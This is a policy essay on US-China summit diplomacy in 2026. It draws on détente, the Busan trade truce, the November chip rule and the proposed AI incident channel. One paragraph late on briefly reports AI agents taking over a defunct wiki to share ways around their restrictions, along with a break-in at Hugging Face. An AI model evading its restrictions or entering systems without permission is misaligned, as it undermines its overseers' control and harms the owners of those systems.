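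Leaders are still tempted to oversell summits. Making a summit sound important helps a president at home, and the president may have left office by the time the other side feels cheated.

### The promise of 1972

On 29 May 1972 President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed a list of Basic Principles for relations between their countries. They promised to show restraint and to base their relations on "peaceful coexistence". They also agreed that "efforts to obtain unilateral advantage at the expense of the other" were inconsistent with their aims.

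The two governments understood these words differently. Moscow saw the text as American recognition that the two powers were equals. In Soviet doctrine, peaceful coexistence ruled out war between them but allowed support for revolutions abroad. Many Americans thought Moscow had promised to stop exploiting conflicts in poorer countries.

In October 1973 Soviet leaders learned a few days ahead that Egypt and Syria would attack Israel, but did not tell Washington. Late in the war Brezhnev threatened to send troops, and the United States put its forces on alert worldwide. Moscow had a grievance too, because Kissinger was using the war to draw Egypt away from the Soviet Union. In 1975 Cuban troops with Soviet support intervened in Angola's civil war. By March 1976 President Ford, facing a challenge from Ronald Reagan for the Republican nomination, had stopped using the word "détente". After the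 Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Carter asked the Senate in January 1980 to delay its debate on a second arms treaty.

The vague text of the Basic Principles let each side treat ordinary rivalry as a broken promise. Better drafting would not have kept Cuban troops out of Angola, though, and détente had other American critics, including senators angry about Soviet limits on Jewish emigration. The Incidents at Sea Agreement, signed four days before the Basic Principles, set specific rules for ships and aircraft and outlived détente. It also dealt with an easier problem, so the comparison only suggests that specific wording helps.

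Trump and Xi used a similarly broad phrase in May 2026, when they agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Xinhua's *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. summit and common understandings* reports that Wang called this the most important political understanding of the visit. The White House said the relationship would rest on "fairness and reciprocity". By September, Wang's list also included respect. According to Xinhua, he said that respect covers each side's core interests, which for Beijing include Taiwan, and that fairness means "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage". CBS News reported that on the same day Trump told reporters the United States was at least a year ahead of China in AI and would stay ahead.

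China accused Washington of bad faith less than two months later, after the US chip rule of 16 November. Its commerce ministry said that Washington had departed from the "important consensus" between the two presidents, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry said the rule ran counter to "common understandings". Neither ministry said which understanding it meant. The published September terms on AI contain nothing about chips. But under Wang's definition of fairness, almost any control that protects an American lead would break the agreement.

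### Two accounts of the same meetings

ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' September terms. The November entries come from Bessent's CNBC interview and the Chinese readout of the Shenzhen meeting.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| September: name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
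| September: status | The two countries "established" it | They agreed on its "establishment" |
| September: next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| September: channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| November: human control | A human involved in military decisions, or in major operations | AI "always remains under human control" |

The difference in names is harmless as long as both sides know they mean the same systems. But outside the Trump administration, "superintelligence" usually means a future AI far more capable than people, so a later American official could argue that an ordinary AI agent shutting down a hospital was not an "SI incident". A sentence in the text stating that the two terms cover the same technology would prevent this.

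An exchange in October would have satisfied the American wording but not the Chinese. The difference was probably due to loose drafting, since Bessent had said on 20 September that the next meeting might be in about two months, according to The Straits Times. If no exchange took place in November, the two governments missed the date under either wording.

Xi's remark on human control, as reported in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), covers all AI, while Bessent described a promise about military decisions only. Beijing could therefore accuse Washington of breaking a promise if an American company let its AI agents run unsupervised, and Washington could accuse Beijing of the same if a Chinese general automated an offensive, even though neither government had put such a promise in writing.

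Trump's descriptions of Xi's views are unreliable. Before the September summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). After Shenzhen, he said that both leaders wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report cited by Mint. Trump's account reversed even though Xi's public position barely changed, with Xi calling for human control of AI on both occasions.

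Some American statements do set expectations usefully. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Beijing wants the UN to lead on AI and will not have liked this, but it learned at the start what Washington would refuse.

### A truce with an end date

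Surprise moves can quickly undo friendly talks, as they did in autumn 2025. American and Chinese trade negotiators met in Madrid in mid-September, and the presidents spoke by telephone on 19 September. Ten days later the US Commerce Department extended its export restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm at least half owned by them. On 9 October China announced sweeping new controls on rare earths, and Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. Greer said Washington had learned of the Chinese controls from public sources, but China's commerce ministry said it had given notice through the two governments' export control dialogue.

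At Busan three weeks later, the presidents settled for suspending the measures. According to the White House, China suspended its October controls and its retaliatory tariffs, while the United States suspended its ownership rule for a year and cut its fentanyl tariffs by ten percentage points. Neither government had to admit that its measures were wrong or give up the power to restore them. Suspension also gives each side a reason for restraint, because the other can quickly restore its measures.

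This truce grew out of a tariff agreement that the two governments reached in Geneva in May 2025 and have since renewed repeatedly. The White House extended the tariff suspension that August to 10 November 2025, and the Busan deal extended it for a year. In September 2026 Bessent announced a two-month extension to 10 January 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026).

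The American fact sheet on Busan also shows how a government can oversell a truce. Near the top, it said China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on rare earths. But under the detailed terms below, China would suspend controls and issue general export licences, which left Beijing able to restrict supplies again. Ten months later, the White House was still seeking a return to "appropriate levels" of shipments, according to CBS News. An American who had read only the top of the fact sheet would conclude that China had cheated.

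Short extensions bring the next confrontation closer. The January deadline falls just after a new Congress takes office. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told Bloomberg, in an article carried by The Straits Times, that Democrats would press for stricter chip controls. China's separate suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November. With deadlines this close together, a dispute over one can easily spread to the others.

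### Should chip controls be on the table?

When the United States proposed the incident channel in September 2026, Greer said that controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment were not part of the proposed AI discussions, according to Khaama Press' *US Proposes AI Security Hotline With China Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*. One reason to keep the two separate is that both countries lose if one mistakes an AI accident for an attack, whereas chip controls are a contest over which country leads. If Beijing can trade progress on safety for concessions on chips, it has reason to hold back on safety until Washington eases the controls, and the talks may produce as little as the Geneva meeting did in 2024.

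The opposing argument is that Washington is asking for China's help with the dangers of AI while trying to stop China from building it. In Washington, Xi urged the two countries to use their strengths instead of guarding against each other, according to The Korea Times. A government that suspects safety rules would lock in an American lead has little reason to help write them, and discussing chip controls in a separate meeting does not remove that suspicion.

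A simple comparison shows what each side is assuming. Let *a* be the chance of useful work on AI safety if the talks exclude chips, *c* the chance that the two governments can agree on chips at all, and *b* the chance of useful safety work once they have. Linkage is worthwhile only if

*c* × *b* > *a*.

If *b* is 0.9 and *a* is 0.3, linkage is worthwhile only when the chance of a chip deal is above one third. That chance is probably much lower, since the administration is tightening controls and many Democrats are demanding more. Opponents of separation would answer that *a* is close to zero, and past talks provide some evidence on this.

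In August 2023 the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and her Chinese counterpart set up a channel to exchange information on export control enforcement. Raimondo said the channel was meant to explain American policy and that she would not negotiate over national security. In October the Biden administration tightened its chip controls. An American official said at the time that the administration had warned Beijing to expect new rules. China objected, but Xi still travelled to Woodside a month later and agreed to AI talks.

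Xi also accepted the Lima statement on nuclear weapons in November 2024, while the chip controls were in force. About two weeks later, Washington tightened the controls again. Beijing responded the next day by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but it did not withdraw the nuclear pledge.

The Busan deal weakens the American claim that export controls are not negotiable, since Washington suspended one. But China obtained the suspension by threatening the supply of rare earths to American factories, and refusing to discuss AI safety would have given it far less leverage. The two governments also negotiated the exchange as part of a trade deal that did not cover AI safety.

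In 2026 China continued talks with the United States despite several new American measures. Early in June its commerce ministry condemned a US move to close "regulatory loopholes" in chip controls, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026). In September China rejected the American accusation that six Chinese firms had copied American AI models. Less than two weeks after the accusation, He Lifeng discussed AI with Bessent in New York.

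The hardest test came on 16 November, when the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a new rule on advanced chips. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies, wherever the centres are. It also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

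China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted. Yet Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to The Straits Times. Reuters' *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026) reported that Xi called for closer coordination on AI risks and said the two countries should manage disagreements they could not resolve immediately so that conflicts did not escalate.

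Tightening controls clearly does not stop Beijing from discussing AI risk. But Xi had other reasons to be friendly. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at Natixis, told Bloomberg that Trump was Xi's best option for stopping further controls. China has also had to give up little in anything it has agreed to on AI so far. The record therefore supports keeping chip controls out of talks on a warning channel or an exchange of views, but it does not show whether China would open its laboratories to evaluators while the United States restricted their access to chips.

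China also has a reason to want warnings, whatever it thinks of chip export controls. *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (2026), an essay for Foreign Policy In Focus, describes how OpenAI agents took over a defunct German wiki in the spring and posted there about 18,000 times, sharing ways around their restrictions. Neither this episode nor the break-in at Hugging Face involved a Chinese model. If American agents can enter foreign computers without permission, Beijing needs someone to call about them.

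Greer's separation is weaker in practice than on paper because the same people handle both subjects. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security describes the November rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Bessent runs the Treasury and leads the AI talks, so Chinese officials who discuss AI accidents with him are dealing with the head of a department that helped write the chip rule. Giving the AI talks to a specialist delegation would make the separation more credible, and reviving the 2023 channel would give officials another place to raise complaints about chips.

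### The American case against talking

Some American sceptics fear that officials will delay necessary measures to avoid spoiling a meeting. The administration did shelve sanctions on China's Ministry of State Security in late 2025, and it suspended its ownership rule for a year, but in both cases the aim was to protect the trade truce. The AI Dialogue did not prevent the November chip rule. The May summit did not stop the State Department from sanctioning three Chinese firms over satellite images that helped Iran strike American forces, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Cancelling the AI talks would do little to make officials who are worried about rare earths more willing to act.

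A second worry is that China will learn more than it reveals. Trump shares this worry and said in September that a country in the lead does not "open it up". In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials argue the opposite, that the talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Both can be true. American engineers can already download and test Chinese open-weight models, but a meeting can show how Chinese officials would react to an accident, which testing cannot. Washington keeps the advantage only if its own delegation does not discuss how American models work.

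The complaint that dialogue rewards the appearance of cooperation is stronger. Washington and Beijing announced an incident channel in September without saying publicly what an incident was or who would answer. A voter could easily have concluded that somebody was now managing the danger. The Basic Principles did similar damage in the 1970s, when later disappointment helped opponents of arms control. But this is mainly an argument against announcing a channel before it exists, and it would be much weaker if the two governments published the date of the first successful test message.

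Refusing to talk also has drawbacks. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes both countries moving towards bans on each other's AI models, partly because each fears that the other will use them for attacks. MacCarthy sees the dialogue as a way to avoid these bans. A US ban would hurt American companies, since Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that offers many models. A few meetings probably could not reverse the trend, but without them each government will have to guess at the reasons for the other's next restriction.

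Chinese expectations are not very high either. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told Bloomberg that summits would not change America's choice to compete and that China "need not harbour excessive illusions". Such scepticism makes the talks more durable, because fewer people will feel betrayed by the next chip rule.

### Working practices

Washington could have given Beijing advance notice of the November rule at little risk. The rule was open to public inspection for three days before it took effect, and overseas data centres serving Chinese AI companies had 90 days to obtain licences, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*. A private message to Beijing the day before would have given Chinese buyers almost no extra time to stockpile. If buyers could evade a rule by rushing orders, Washington could disclose its subject and date but withhold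 its terms. Bessent warned in a speech on 10 November that the two countries "should harbor no illusions" about their differences, but The Straits Times' report of the speech mentions no coming chip rule.

Governments should also avoid reinterpreting rules retroactively. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department now says its ban on supplying computing power to Chinese companies has applied since 2023. Firms that thought their arrangements were lawful learned that they had been breaking the rules for years. Beijing can reasonably ask what other seemingly permitted activities Washington might later say were banned.

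Notice of a hostile step and an explanation of its origins both help a rival read it correctly. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the unusual wording about who wrote the rule as a sign of disagreement inside the US government. Chen Hong of East China Normal University likewise blamed domestic pressure and rivalry between departments, according to Global Times. On that reading, Beijing could be angry at the rule and still deal with Trump.

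Expiry dates suit tariffs and export bans, because a measure that lapses unless someone renews it gives both sides a regular chance to step back without conceding anything. The incident channel should not have an expiry date, because one side could threaten to let it lapse during a trade dispute. The US-Soviet hotline had none. The truce would work better if it were renewed for a year at a time, on dates well away from summits and elections.

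The agenda for AI should be short enough to finish. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, suggested in Shenzhen that the two sides build trust by starting with something relatively easy, such as farm trade. The equivalent in AI might be a way to define urgent safety concerns, which the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposed before the September talks. Naming two offices and sending a test message between them would be easier still. DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the May summit, describes months of expectations about deals followed by uneven progress. Governments can avoid raising expectations they may not meet by announcing steps on AI only after completing them.

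Finally, the two governments should agree on a single text in both languages before either describes it publicly. They did this with the 2015 cyber terms, which they published separately in identical words. Where they cannot agree, they could follow the Shanghai Communiqué of February 1972, which set out their opposing positions on Taiwan and other disputes in separate paragraphs. A similar AI text could state that the United States will keep its chip controls, that China opposes them, and that neither government will suspend the incident channel because of them. Beijing could still protest against the next rule, but it could not easily say that Trump had promised not to issue it.
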